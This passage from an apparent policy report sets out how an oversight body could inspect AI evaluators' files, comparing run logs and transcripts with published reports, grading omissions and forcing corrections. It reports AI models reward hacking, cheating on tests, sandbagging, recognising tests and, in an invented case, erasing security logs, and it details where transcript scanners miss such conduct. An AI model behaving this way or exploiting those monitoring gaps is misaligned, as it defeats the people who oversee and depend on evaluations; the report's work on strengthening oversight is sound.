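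Suppose an evaluator values access to a developer's models at $1 million and could keep that access by dropping a finding. To deter the evaluator, the penalty would have to exceed about $6.7 million under the sampling scheme, but only about $1.7 million under full coverage. Few nonprofit evaluators could pay the larger sum. Reputational damage might hurt an evaluator more than a fine, though it is hard to quantify.

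Deterrence works less well against honest mistakes. The staff who discarded the crashed runs in the invented monitoring case were not weighing a gain against a penalty. If they had expected an inspection, they might still have read the runs before discarding them and written down a reason.

Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose a more detailed model of accounting firms but have not yet estimated it. They treat the chance of a reported deficiency as the chance that one exists times the chance that inspectors detect and report it. A reported rate of 10 per cent could therefore mean that deficiencies existed in 20 per cent of cases and inspectors reported half of them, or that they existed in 10 per cent and inspectors reported them all. In the model, firms worry about both the current inspection and the closer scrutiny that would follow a bad result. An AI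 oversight body that already inspected every engagement could still use the threat of closer scrutiny by spending more hours on evaluators with recent deficiencies.

### The cost of inspecting every file

The estimate below is for an engagement with 1,000 test runs and a 60-page report. It assumes that the evaluator has kept a complete run log and all its drafts, and that the inspectors already know the software.

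| Task | Inspector hours |
|---|---|
| Reading the contract, test plan and published report | 16 |
| Matching the run log with the developer's usage records | 16 |
| Reading 150 transcripts at 20 minutes each | 50 |
| Checking scores and exclusions | 30 |
| Comparing drafts and developer comments | 24 |
| Interviewing five people, with two inspectors present | 20 |
| Writing comments, considering the reply and internal review | 44 |
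| Total | 200 |

Inspecting forty files would take 8,000 hours, a year's work for five inspectors at 1,600 hours each. At $400,000 per inspector, including overheads, this would cost $2 million a year, or $50,000 a file. Inspecting ten files would cost $500,000.

The PCAOB's figures suggest this may be too low. It has more than 500 inspectors and commonly reviews over 900 audits a year, according to a board member's statement on its 2026 budget. If each inspector works 1,600 hours a year, that is nearly 900 hours per audit. The PCAOB's *2025 Budget by Cost Category* lists $177 million for registration and inspections, or nearly $200,000 per audit. Both averages overstate the work of reviewing a single audit because they include reviews of firms' quality control.

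If each AI evaluation also took 900 hours to inspect, inspecting all 40 would need about 23 inspectors and cost $9 million. Four large developers splitting that cost would pay $2.25 million each, so full coverage looks affordable while there are only dozens of engagements a year. With several hundred, the oversight body would have to go back to sampling.

An evaluator that works inside a developer all year, as METR's team at Anthropic does, could produce far more than 1,000 runs and many internal documents. Inspectors could treat every three months of this work as a separate engagement.

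### Before publication, soon after it, or once a year

Most of the auditors whose work the PCAOB inspected in 2025 would have signed their opinions early that year. The results for the six largest firms appeared about eighteen months later, in August 2026. The previous year's results came out on 31 March, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

On that timetable, an inspector would often correct a report on an AI model that the developer had already replaced. The correction could improve the evaluator's next report, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

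The table compares three possible schedules for 40 engagements. The costs are based on the assumptions that inspectors who have to be ready for each new draft spend a third of their time waiting, and that grouping inspections into one annual visit saves 10 per cent of the work.

| | Before publication | Soon after publication | Once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the evaluator's report | Several weeks | None | None |
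| Time from publication to result | None | About two months | Up to 14 months |
| Illustrative annual cost | $3 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| Main advantage | Can stop a misleading report | Evidence is still fresh | Shows patterns across engagements |

Of the three options, only inspection before publication can stop a misleading report from reaching readers. But it could also delay a warning about a dangerous model while the developer released it. Inspectors who had cleared a report might later be reluctant to admit that they had missed something. The oversight body could reserve this option for cases with a credible tip, and let the evaluator publish after ten working days even if the inspectors had not finished.

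The best time for most inspections is soon after publication, when staff still remember why they excluded a run, the developer is more likely to have its usage records, and the model may still be available for re-performance. Two inspectors could do 200 hours of work in about three weeks. With two weeks for the evaluator's reply and another two or three for review, the result would be ready in about two months. The PCAOB's 30-day periods for replies and appeals would be too long for this schedule.

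If there is no report, the inspection could start when the contract ends or 90 days after the last test run, whichever comes first. Without such a deadline, an evaluator could avoid inspection indefinitely by saying its report is not finished yet.

An annual visit would still be useful for checking an evaluator's general policies and comparing its files. An inspector who reads one file may reasonably accept that the evaluator discarded three runs for technical reasons. That explanation would be much harder to accept if the evaluator had discarded runs in ten engagements and the discarded runs nearly always had results that were bad for the developer.

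## How to compare the raw record with the published report

Once inspectors have obtained an engagement's file, they have to compare it with the report to find what the report leaves out or weakens. No published manual appears to explain how to do this for AI evaluations. The procedure below adapts audit inspection and borrows methods that AI researchers use to check their own tests. Medical researchers have similarly compared drug-trial files with the journal articles about the trials.

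The order matters, because inspectors who begin with the report's conclusions are likely to look for evidence that supports them. They should:

1. Match the test plan, run log, stored transcripts and reported runs.
2. List every significant result in the record before reading the report's conclusions.
3. Trace each result forward to the report, and each claim in the report back to its evidence.
4. Rescore a sample of runs, and repeat some of them if possible.
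5. Compare successive drafts, and link each change to the developer's comments.
6. Interview the staff.
7. Decide whether each gap is justified, unexplained or contradicted by the record, and whether it is material.

### Matching the runs

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The plan has 40 tasks with 30 attempts at each, and the log lists all 1,200 runs. The published report gives a success rate of 12 per cent, based on 900 runs. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the rate reaches 15 per cent.

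| Group of runs | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the report | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Left out for documented technical reasons | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Left out with no stated reason | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| In the log, but with no stored transcript | 60 | Unknown | Unknown |

At this stage inspectors need only the list of runs behind the report's figures. They should match runs task by task, because totals can agree by accident. If the evaluator had dropped one task and run another task 60 times instead of 30, the log would still contain 1,200 runs.

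Inspectors should check the 150 technical failures too. They can open 30 of them and look for the fault that the evaluator recorded in each. They should also search the 900 reported runs for the same faults. A network error may be a sound reason to discard a run, but an evaluator might have applied it only when the model had done something alarming before the error.

The 90 unexplained exclusions are more serious. They included 36 successes, whereas 90 runs chosen at random from the 990 without a technical fault would have included about 13. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. Putting the 90 back gives 144 successes in 990 runs, or 14.5 per cent.

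The evaluator should have kept the 60 missing transcripts, so their absence is a deficiency in the records whatever happened in those runs. Without them, the success rate could be anywhere from 13.7 per cent (144 of 1,050), if all 60 runs failed, to 19.4 per cent, if all 60 succeeded. Fourteen successes among them would be enough to reach the 15 per cent at which the developer promised stronger safeguards.

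The developer's usage records may narrow this range. Suppose no successful run used fewer than 200,000 tokens, and 50 of the missing runs used fewer than 20,000. Then probably no more than ten of the 60 succeeded, which would keep the rate just below 15 per cent. Inspectors should also check when the missing runs took place. Sixty consecutive runs lost when a disk filled up one afternoon are less worrying than 60 scattered across the tasks on which the model did best.

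### Listing the results first

Inspectors next list every significant result in the record, noting the run numbers, what the model did, how often it did it, and how serious it seems. They should date the list before anyone who helped write it reads the report's conclusions. A colleague can read the report's description of the method and tell them whatever they need to know to understand the transcripts.

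An experiment with AI auditors suggests that this precaution is worthwhile. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 borderline cases in which one AI model made a decision that the evidence did not quite support and another audited it. When the first model could not respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. When the first model could explain itself, the auditor dropped its objection in about 12 per cent of cases without new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4 per cent. Human inspectors may be harder or easier to sway, but an evaluator's report is also an explanation by the party under review.

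Inspectors need to decide which events count as significant before they start reading. For the network test, these might include every successful break-in, any attempt to attack a machine outside the simulation or to mislead the evaluator, and anything staff called surprising in their messages.

Some evaluators may have written a similar list themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards preregistration as good practice. Under its definition, an evaluator documents and approves its experiments and a draft report of the results before it starts working with the model. Inspectors could see from the draft which results the evaluator thought important before it knew them.

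### How many transcripts to read

If a share p of the transcripts contain some behaviour, and inspectors read n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one example is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single transcript does not contain the behaviour, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of the n transcripts does.

| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Read 100 | Read 150 | Read 300 |
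|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14% | 26% |

If inspectors read 300 transcripts and see no attempt to escape from the simulation, they can conclude that such attempts probably occur in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, but not that they never occur.

Reading 300 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and reading all 1,140 would take 380. Inspectors with 50 hours could read 150. In this example, they should read all 90 of the unexplained exclusions and choose the other 60 at random from the remaining 1,050. However, 60 random transcripts give only a 45 per cent chance of finding behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of those 1,050.

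Inspectors can also choose transcripts that look unusual. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that ended close to a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. The authors include staff of the British and American government testing bodies and of METR. In their worked example, they remove incomplete runs before searching. This is reasonable when checking an evaluation of a model's abilities, but inspectors should search those runs too.

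### Searching transcripts with AI models

A scanner is a program that searches transcripts for a particular behaviour. Some scanners look for keywords, while others give each transcript to a language model with instructions on what to look for. Inspect Scout and Docent are two widely used tools for this. Scanners make it practical to search a whole file, but their accuracy depends heavily on the behaviour being searched for.

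Refusals are easy to detect with a language model. Dubois and colleagues found that searching for keywords such as "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, while a language model agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 400 samples. Its F1 score was 0.998, where 1 means that a scanner misses nothing and raises no false alarms.

Cheating and deliberate underperformance are harder to detect. To test scanners, METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts and had people review 2,690 of them. At a threshold where the scanners wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless runs, the best ones caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad runs.

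At that level of accuracy, a scanner would save inspectors a lot of time. Suppose 11 of the 1,140 transcripts in the network test contain an attempt to mislead the evaluator. A scanner that catches 85 per cent of these attempts would find about nine of them and raise about 56 false alarms. Inspectors could read all 65 flagged transcripts in 22 hours. They should also read a random sample of the others. The sample would probably not include either of the two missed attempts, but it would show if the scanner was missing dozens.

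Several studies suggest that scanners do worse on the kind of transcript an inspector would have. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six language models detect reward hacking, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. The best were right more than 93 per cent of the time, but the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on transcripts in which an AI agent used tools over many turns, as it would in the network test.

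Finding the exact step at which a model cheated is harder still. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), four recent language models scored only 51 to 53 out of 100 on F1 when identifying the commands used to cheat in 169 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69 per cent of these commands on average, but nearly half of those it picked were not used to cheat. Inspectors therefore need to read more than the passage that a scanner highlights.

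An inspector does not know in advance what an evaluator may have left out, so unfamiliar behaviour is a particular problem. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave an AI agent a set of orders to check and a score for the share it completed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as the scanner, caught 9 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score in ways its instructions described, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then tested Gemini on a trick its instructions did not mention, in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of the 25 examples, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly.

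A smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that never happened. Inspectors would do better to ask a scanner to describe anything unusual, and then judge it themselves. Dubois and colleagues also advise making the scanner cite the relevant passage, which reduces false claims about what a transcript contains.

A transcript can also lack the evidence an inspector needs. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could tell if an agent had actually exploited a weakness in a test. A detector that used only transcripts was right 36 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for a system with records from the computers that ran the test. Inspectors should ask for those records too.

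### Tracing results forward and claims back

Once inspectors have a dated list of results, they can look for each result in the report. They then look in the file for the evidence behind each claim in the report. The table gives four examples from the network test.

| Starting point | What inspectors look for | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| In the record, 36 of the 90 unexplained runs succeeded | Any mention of these runs in the report | None |
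| In the record, the model erased the target's security logs in 7 runs | A description of this behaviour | "The model sometimes tidied up its files" |
| The report gives a 12 per cent success rate | The 900 runs and their scores | The arithmetic is correct |
| The report states that the model never tried to leave the simulation | The search that supports this | One keyword search |

The sentence about tidying up may be a softened finding, because a reader would not guess from it that the model had destroyed evidence of a break-in.

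Inspectors should take particular care with a claim that something never happened, because the evidence for it is a search that found nothing. They should establish how many transcripts the evaluator searched, how it searched them, and how often that method misses real cases. A single keyword search cannot support such a claim, even if the claim is true.

### Rescoring a sample

Inspectors should rescore some of the runs without seeing the original scores. In the network test, they might rescore 100 transcripts, including some that the evaluator reclassified after the first scoring.

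Inspectors should expect some disagreement about which tasks are faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for faulty tasks in a test of airline customer service. Their verdicts matched those of an earlier team at Amazon on 41 of the 50 tasks. Two language models doing the same job found more than 90 per cent of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but roughly three in ten of the tasks the models flagged were sound.

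The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose inspectors disagree with the evaluator on 12 of the 100 runs. If the errors were random, about half would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and half would make it look safer. If 11 of the 12 made the model look safer, inspectors should ask why, because random errors would produce such a lopsided result only about three times in 1,000.

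Rereading transcripts can also show that the test itself was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 50 airline tasks had errors, such as a supposedly correct answer that broke the airline's own policy. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent when the faulty tasks were removed. A similar mistake in a test of hacking skills would make a model look much safer than it is, even if the report matched the scores exactly.

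Errors can also inflate scores. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to cybersecurity puzzles on public websites, so their scores overstated their hacking ability.

Sometimes the result depends mainly on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Discarding the affected runs gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270, which is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

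METR told readers how much its figure depended on the rule, in a post that OpenAI had to review and approve. Another evaluator might publish only the lowest figure. Inspectors with the transcripts could calculate the other figures, check whether the evaluator chose its rule before seeing the results, and ask why the report did not mention the difference.

### Repeating the test

Inspectors can re-perform a test by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the test environment or by running the model again.

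Replaying a recorded run does not require the model. Kezendirane fed each agent's recorded actions into a new simulator and required it to reproduce every result. He then reversed the suspected manipulation and recalculated the score to see whether it had been inflated. Inspectors could use the same method to check whether a break-in succeeded, provided the evaluator had kept the test environment or the instructions for rebuilding it.

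Running the model again is more difficult. The International Network points out that a model's answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider's computers process requests. The same model may also have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. Inspectors would need the original version and settings, including which safeguards were on.

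Even an exact repeat of the evaluation may tell inspectors little, because a model with a true success rate of 12 per cent would usually succeed between 6 and 18 times in 100 new runs. To distinguish reliably between 12 and 14.5 per cent, inspectors would need about 1,400 runs, more than the evaluator originally did. Checking the run log is a much easier way to establish that the evaluator left out 36 successes.

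The model may also no longer be available. While Quan and colleagues were still testing their six detectors, Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable on the commercial service they were using, so they had its results for only 4,602 of 5,021 items. To prevent this, rules or contracts could require the developer to keep each evaluated version and give inspectors access to it for, say, a year.

Re-performance is most useful when the file is suspect or incomplete. If the 60 missing runs all came from two tasks, inspectors could repeat those tasks 100 times. If half the repeats succeeded, many of the missing runs probably did too, though inspectors still would not know what happened in any particular one.

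### Comparing the drafts

Inspectors can use ordinary software to mark every difference between successive drafts. They can then match each change to the developer's comments and the evaluator's replies. They should separate corrections of fact from changes that make a finding sound less serious.

For the network test, the match might look like this:

| Change | Developer's comment | Inspector's view |
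|---|---|---|
| "42 tasks" becomes "40 tasks" | The plan has 40 | A correct factual change |
| A password disappears | It still works on a live system | Justified on security grounds |
| "Erased security logs" becomes "tidied up its files" | The original wording is alarmist | A softened finding, unless the transcripts support the new wording |
| A paragraph on failed safeguards disappears | None | Ask the staff |

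Most edits that follow developer comments will probably favour the developer, because developers have little reason to ask for harsher criticism. A one-sided pattern in these edits therefore proves less than one in rescoring, and inspectors have to check each important change against the evidence.

METR already does some of this in public when it publishes successive versions of a review with notes on what changed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It promised to update its review if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinions. Readers could see how METR's judgement had changed, but an inspector would also want the private drafts and messages from between those dates.

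### Interviewing the staff

Inspectors should interview staff after working through the documents, when they know which gaps to ask about. They should speak to people separately and include the junior staff who ran the tests. Each interview should start with open questions, such as which result surprised the person most, before the inspectors bring up the 90 unexplained runs.

An explanation is a reason to look for more evidence. Suppose a scorer recalls that the team discarded 90 runs because someone had accidentally left the answers in a folder the model could read. This would explain the high success rate. Inspectors can check whether the folder appears in the 90 transcripts and whether any of the 900 reported runs had it too.

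Strange Loop Canon suggests a rule for AI auditors that would also suit human ones. An objection should stand until the other side supplies evidence that answers it, or the auditor withdraws it and explains why. The rule is strict, according to the essay, because a good argument can sometimes resolve a doubt without new facts. Inspectors could accept such an argument if they recorded it and a colleague who had not attended the interview agreed.

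### Deciding what each gap means

Finally, inspectors put each gap into one of three classes. The 90 runs could fall into any of them, depending on what inspectors find in the interviews and transcripts.

| Class | What inspectors find | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The answers were visible to the model in all 90 runs and in none of the 900 | The 12 per cent stands, but the evaluator should have recorded and disclosed the exclusion |
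| Unexplained | The transcripts look normal and nobody remembers why the team left them out | The evaluator cannot justify reporting 12 per cent instead of 14.5 |
| Contradicted by the record | Staff blame a server crash, but the transcripts show that all 90 runs finished normally | The stated reason is false, and someone should investigate why staff gave it |

If the gap remains unexplained, inspectors may conclude that the evaluator left out 90 apparently valid runs, that these runs succeeded more than three times as often as the others, and that leaving them out lowered the published rate. They should not conclude that anyone meant to hide the successes, because a researcher may have copied the wrong rows into a spreadsheet by mistake. The comparison also doesn't prove that the true rate is 14.5 per cent, since the omitted runs may have had a fault that nobody recorded.

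Inspectors also could not blame the developer without evidence that it took part. The evidence of pressure would be much stronger if the first draft had given 14.5 per cent, the developer had objected, and the second draft had given 12 per cent with no new analysis.

Finally, inspectors need to decide whether the gaps between the record and the report are material. A reasonable test is whether the missing information could change someone's decision about whether to release, buy or regulate the model. Inspectors should apply this test to the gaps together as well as individually, because several small omissions can add up to a misleading report.

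By this test, the 90 runs are material unless the evaluator can justify leaving them out. Including them raises the success rate by about a fifth, to 14.5 per cent, which is within half a percentage point of the developer's threshold. That rate is also just outside the range a careful reader would infer from the published figure, because sampling error with 900 runs is about two points either way. The 60 missing transcripts are material too, because they could take the rate past the threshold.

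A percentage is the wrong measure for some findings. If the model attacked a real computer outside the simulation in one run out of 1,140, including that run would hardly change any average, but a reader would still want to know about it. Inspectors should treat a new kind of dangerous behaviour as material even if it happened once.

### What the file cannot show

Comparing the file with the report cannot reveal the results of tests that the evaluator never ran or that the developer blocked. It also cannot reveal doubts that nobody wrote down, although someone may mention them in an interview.

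Weak elicitation is harder to notice. Elicitation means finding the instructions, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in which installing missing software raised performance by 10 per cent, and another study in which agents kept improving as their budget rose to 50 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped each run at two million tokens could publish a low score even though its records were complete and honest. Inspectors might catch the problem if the evaluator had tried larger budgets, got better results and then reported the results from smaller ones. If it never tried larger budgets, inspectors could criticise the method but not calculate how much ability the test had missed.

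The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and the International Network warns that it may not mention this. METR (2025) thinks some deliberate underperformance is probably impossible to detect from transcripts, and its scanners could detect much of the rest only with the model's reasoning text. Inspectors could therefore find that an evaluator's report matches the transcripts perfectly, even though both are wrong about the model.

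Softened findings are harder to establish than omitted numbers. Inspectors can count 36 successes in the file and see that the report mentions none of them, so the evaluator can dispute only whether they matter. To show that a finding was softened, inspectors first have to decide what a fair description would have been, and experts may honestly disagree about that.

In the earlier monitoring tool case, the phrase "no consistent tendency" was literally true. Some experts would accept it as a summary of the single run that the evaluator scored as sabotage, while others would insist that the report give the number. It is much easier to show that the report omitted the other five incidents.

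Inspectors have a stronger case if the evaluator's own descriptions of a result conflict. If researchers called the erasure of the logs "the most worrying result so far" in their messages, but it was described in the report as tidying up, inspectors can rely on the researchers' judgement instead of their own. They could also check how the evaluator described similar behaviour by another developer's model.

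Where no such evidence exists, inspectors could show the transcripts to five outside experts who have not read the report and ask each to choose the most accurate of several descriptions, ranging from mild to severe. If all five chose a description stronger than the published wording, the inspectors could reasonably record that the evaluator softened the finding. If two chose wording as mild as the evaluator's, the inspectors should not record this.

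## What to publish about deficiencies, and how to correct a report

Once inspectors find that a report omits something, the oversight body must decide how serious the omission is, whom to tell, and what the evaluator must do about it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest existing plan. An oversight body would review samples of the work of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and give each review one of three outcomes: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient.

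### Four grades of deficiency

The label "materially deficient" could cover both an evaluator that lost its transcripts and one that hid a result. Readers need to know which happened, so the oversight body could use four grades instead. The table shows how they would apply to variations on the invented network test, in which the evaluator left out 90 runs and reported a success rate of 12 per cent.

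| Grade | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor records | A required record is missing, but nothing indicates that the report is wrong | The 90 runs had a real fault, but nobody wrote down why the team excluded them |
| Unexplained omission | A significant result is missing from the report, and the file does not support any reason for leaving it out | The 90 runs were valid, but including them leaves the rate at 12 per cent |
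| Omission that changes a safety conclusion | With the missing result included, the evidence no longer supports a conclusion in the report | Including the 90 runs raises the rate to 14.5 per cent |
| Deliberate concealment | Someone knew the result mattered and left it out to mislead readers | A manager's message asks staff to "lose" the 90 runs |

Inspectors can grade a softened finding the same way, by asking what would change if the report had used the wording the evidence supports.

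An omission can undermine a safety conclusion without proving it false. Suppose the evaluator concluded that the model was below the developer's 15 per cent threshold. With the 900 reported runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) is 9.9 to 14.1 per cent, so the conclusion looks sound. With the 90 omitted runs added, the interval is 12.3 to 16.7 per cent. The model may still be below the threshold, but the evaluator no longer has good evidence that it is.

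Concealment requires intent, and a false explanation does not prove intent, since people misremember. A separate enforcement team should investigate suspected concealment and hold a hearing, as happens at the PCAOB. Meanwhile, the oversight body can publish the omission under one of the other grades, so that the correction does not have to wait for a finding on intent.

The PCAOB is considering a severity scale of its own. In August 2026 it posted discussion slides that its staff had written but its board had not approved (PCAOB 2026). The staff would replace the present parts of the inspection report with three levels: audit failure, improvement required, and no or limited improvement required. Inspectors would consider how wrong the accounts could be and how an error would affect the people who use them. Reports would leave out breaches that were less than significant. An AI oversight body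 should at least publish a count of minor deficiencies, so that readers can see any pattern across engagements.

### Judging work without an accepted standard

Kalkar and colleagues point out that no standards or institutions yet exist for establishing whether AI evaluators are competent and their methods valid. Inspectors can start by comparing the work with the evaluator's own commitments, including the test plan, the contract and any guidance it promised to follow. They can also check the report against the file. If the report gives 12 per cent and the file supports 14.5 per cent, inspectors can identify the conflict without deciding how best to test an AI model.

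Some recent guidance would make this easier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Inspectors could then ask whether an omitted result bears on the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, checks whether a report describes results under alternative conditions and states what would falsify its conclusions. If the evaluator in the network test had written beforehand that it would need strong evidence of a rate below 15 per cent, it would be hard to dispute later that the 90 runs mattered.

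However, an evaluator could avoid breaching its own commitments by making very few. The oversight body therefore needs at least one rule that applies to every evaluator: a report must include every result that could change one of its conclusions, or disclose that the evaluator has withheld such a result. Inspectors could still recommend other good practices, but should record a deficiency only where they can cite this rule or the evaluator's own commitment.

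### Whom to name

| Choice | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Name the evaluator only | Whose work has had problems | They cannot tell which report is wrong |
| Name the developer and model too | Which report they should not rely on | They may blame the developer for the evaluator's mistake |
| Publish rates only | How common deficiencies are | They cannot act on a rate when choosing a model |
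| Hold criticism back during a remedy period | Nothing at first | They go on relying on a faulty report |

The PCAOB replaces clients' names with letters, which protects companies that may have done nothing wrong. The letters hide the clients' identities because there are thousands of listed companies, but there are few frontier developers, and their evaluators are often publicly known. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. If an entry described a biological test of "Developer A" in a particular month, many people in the field could guess the developer. To prevent this, the oversight body would have to remove the subject, the date and the model, and even then suspicion could fall on developers unconnected to the report.

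Anonymity also keeps the information from those who need it. A company deciding whether to let a model into its computer network needs to know whether the faulty hacking test was run on that model. If it learns only that 3 of 40 inspected reports were deficient, it can't tell whether to trust the one it is reading. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, had this problem with documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The documents mentioned about 600 clinical trials, but he could not identify most of them because of redactions.

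For any omission, the oversight body should name the evaluator, the developer and the model, and state whether inspectors found evidence that the developer took part in it. If the model is unreleased or the developer is still fixing a security flaw, the oversight body could immediately announce that an entry is pending and say when it will be published.

Holding back criticism makes more sense for poor records. An evaluator could have 90 days to fix its record-keeping before the oversight body published the details. US law gives accounting firms 12 months to fix quality-control problems, which is longer than many models stay in use.

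### How publicity could change behaviour

Publishing deficiencies should help careful evaluators if the oversight body also lists inspections that found nothing wrong. An evaluator with ten clean inspections could show the results to governments, insurers and large customers, which otherwise have little evidence of an evaluator's care. A developer that expects to be named in an entry would also have a reason not to press the evaluator for a doubtful edit.

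Developers may look for evaluators who cause less trouble. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A developer that wanted to avoid publicity might choose an evaluator that tests narrowly. Such an evaluator would find few problems and so have few to omit from its report, and deficiency counts alone would make it look better than a thorough competitor.

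Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The oversight body could also publish the scope of each evaluation beside the inspection result and require a developer that changes evaluator to explain why.

Evaluators need a reason to report their own mistakes too. Suppose inspectors catch 60 per cent of omissions and impose the same penalty whether or not the evaluator reports the omission first. An evaluator that doesn't report it faces 60 per cent of the penalty on average, while one that does faces all of it. Reporting lowers the expected penalty only if the oversight body reduces the penalty by more than 40 per cent for evaluators that report.

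### Getting the correction to readers

Auditors already have a procedure for correcting a published report, the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. An auditor who learns of facts that would have changed its report must first find out whether those facts are reliable. It then advises the client to inform the people relying on the accounts, usually by issuing revised accounts with a new audit report. If the effect would take a long time to work out, the client should immediately tell readers to stop relying on the old version. If the client refuses, the auditor informs every director, then warns regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report.

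The version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 covers audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The auditor must either obtain the evidence or take the same steps to prevent further reliance on its report.

An AI evaluator publishes its own report, so it should not need the developer's help to correct it. But a developer with a contractual veto over publication could block the correction, so the contract should give the evaluator the right to make one. For an omission that changes a safety conclusion, the steps might be:

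1. Within two working days, the evaluator gives the evidence privately to the developer's head of safety and to the regulator.
2. Within five working days, it adds a notice to the original report that readers should not rely on the affected conclusion.
3. Within 20 working days, it publishes a corrected report with a list of the changes, and keeps the old version available.
4. It sends the correction to everyone it knows to be relying on the report, and the developer corrects any document that repeats the old figure.

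If the evaluator misses a deadline, the oversight body should publish the notice, because the evaluator may never correct the report voluntarily. Seife found 78 journal articles about drug trials in which FDA inspectors had discovered serious violations. Only three mentioned the violations, and he found no later corrections.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a route for findings by evaluators who work inside a developer. A senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings, serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and the developer publishes a plan for responding. The paper recommends involving the government when other mechanisms have failed to address particularly serious or unresolved concerns. The regulator should hear sooner when a published safety conclusion is wrong, because it may be relying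 on that conclusion.

The public notice must not help an attacker, but it can describe the test in general terms, as the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute recommends. If the model had broken into the simulated network through a flaw in a widely used security product, the notice could give the number of successes and the effect on the conclusion without naming the product or describing the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and include the third party's statement in their report. A cleared inspector could similarly confirm that the omitted details do not change the meaning of the notice.

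### The right of reply

The evaluator should have ten working days to answer a draft entry, and so should the developer, because the entry will name it. The oversight body should publish both replies in full except for dangerous or legally protected material. Neither the evaluator nor the developer should be able to stop publication.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending technical disputes between a company and its IVO to a panel of one or more IVOs that took no part in the original work. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the record. A similar panel could hear disputes between an evaluator and its inspectors, if at least half its members came from outside the field. The regulator should receive the finding before the panel meets.

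### If the oversight body withholds a finding

An oversight body can also drop findings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay on the largest accounting firms suggests that in 2026 the PCAOB's board may have removed deficiencies its staff had proposed, or the SEC may have overturned them. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, because the process is confidential. It points to the sharp fall in deficiencies and to the dates of the four reports, which were identical the year before but up to nine weeks apart this time. It recommends that companies ask their auditors which findings in the draft were left out of the final version.

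Regulators may have defensible reasons for staying silent about deficiencies. After problems emerged at Cetero, a drug-testing company that admitted misconduct, the FDA said it was hard to explain why faults that seemed highly significant for patients actually weren't. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that some of Cetero's suspect research meanwhile entered the scientific literature unchallenged.

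An AI oversight body could publish a yearly count of the findings its inspectors drafted, showing how many it published, how many it downgraded and how many it dropped. If inspectors drafted nine and the body published six, readers would know to ask about the other three. Inspectors will sometimes be wrong, so the count should separate findings dropped because of new evidence from those dropped for other reasons. An outside body such as the GAO should be able to read all the drafts.

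### From a required correction to loss of accreditation

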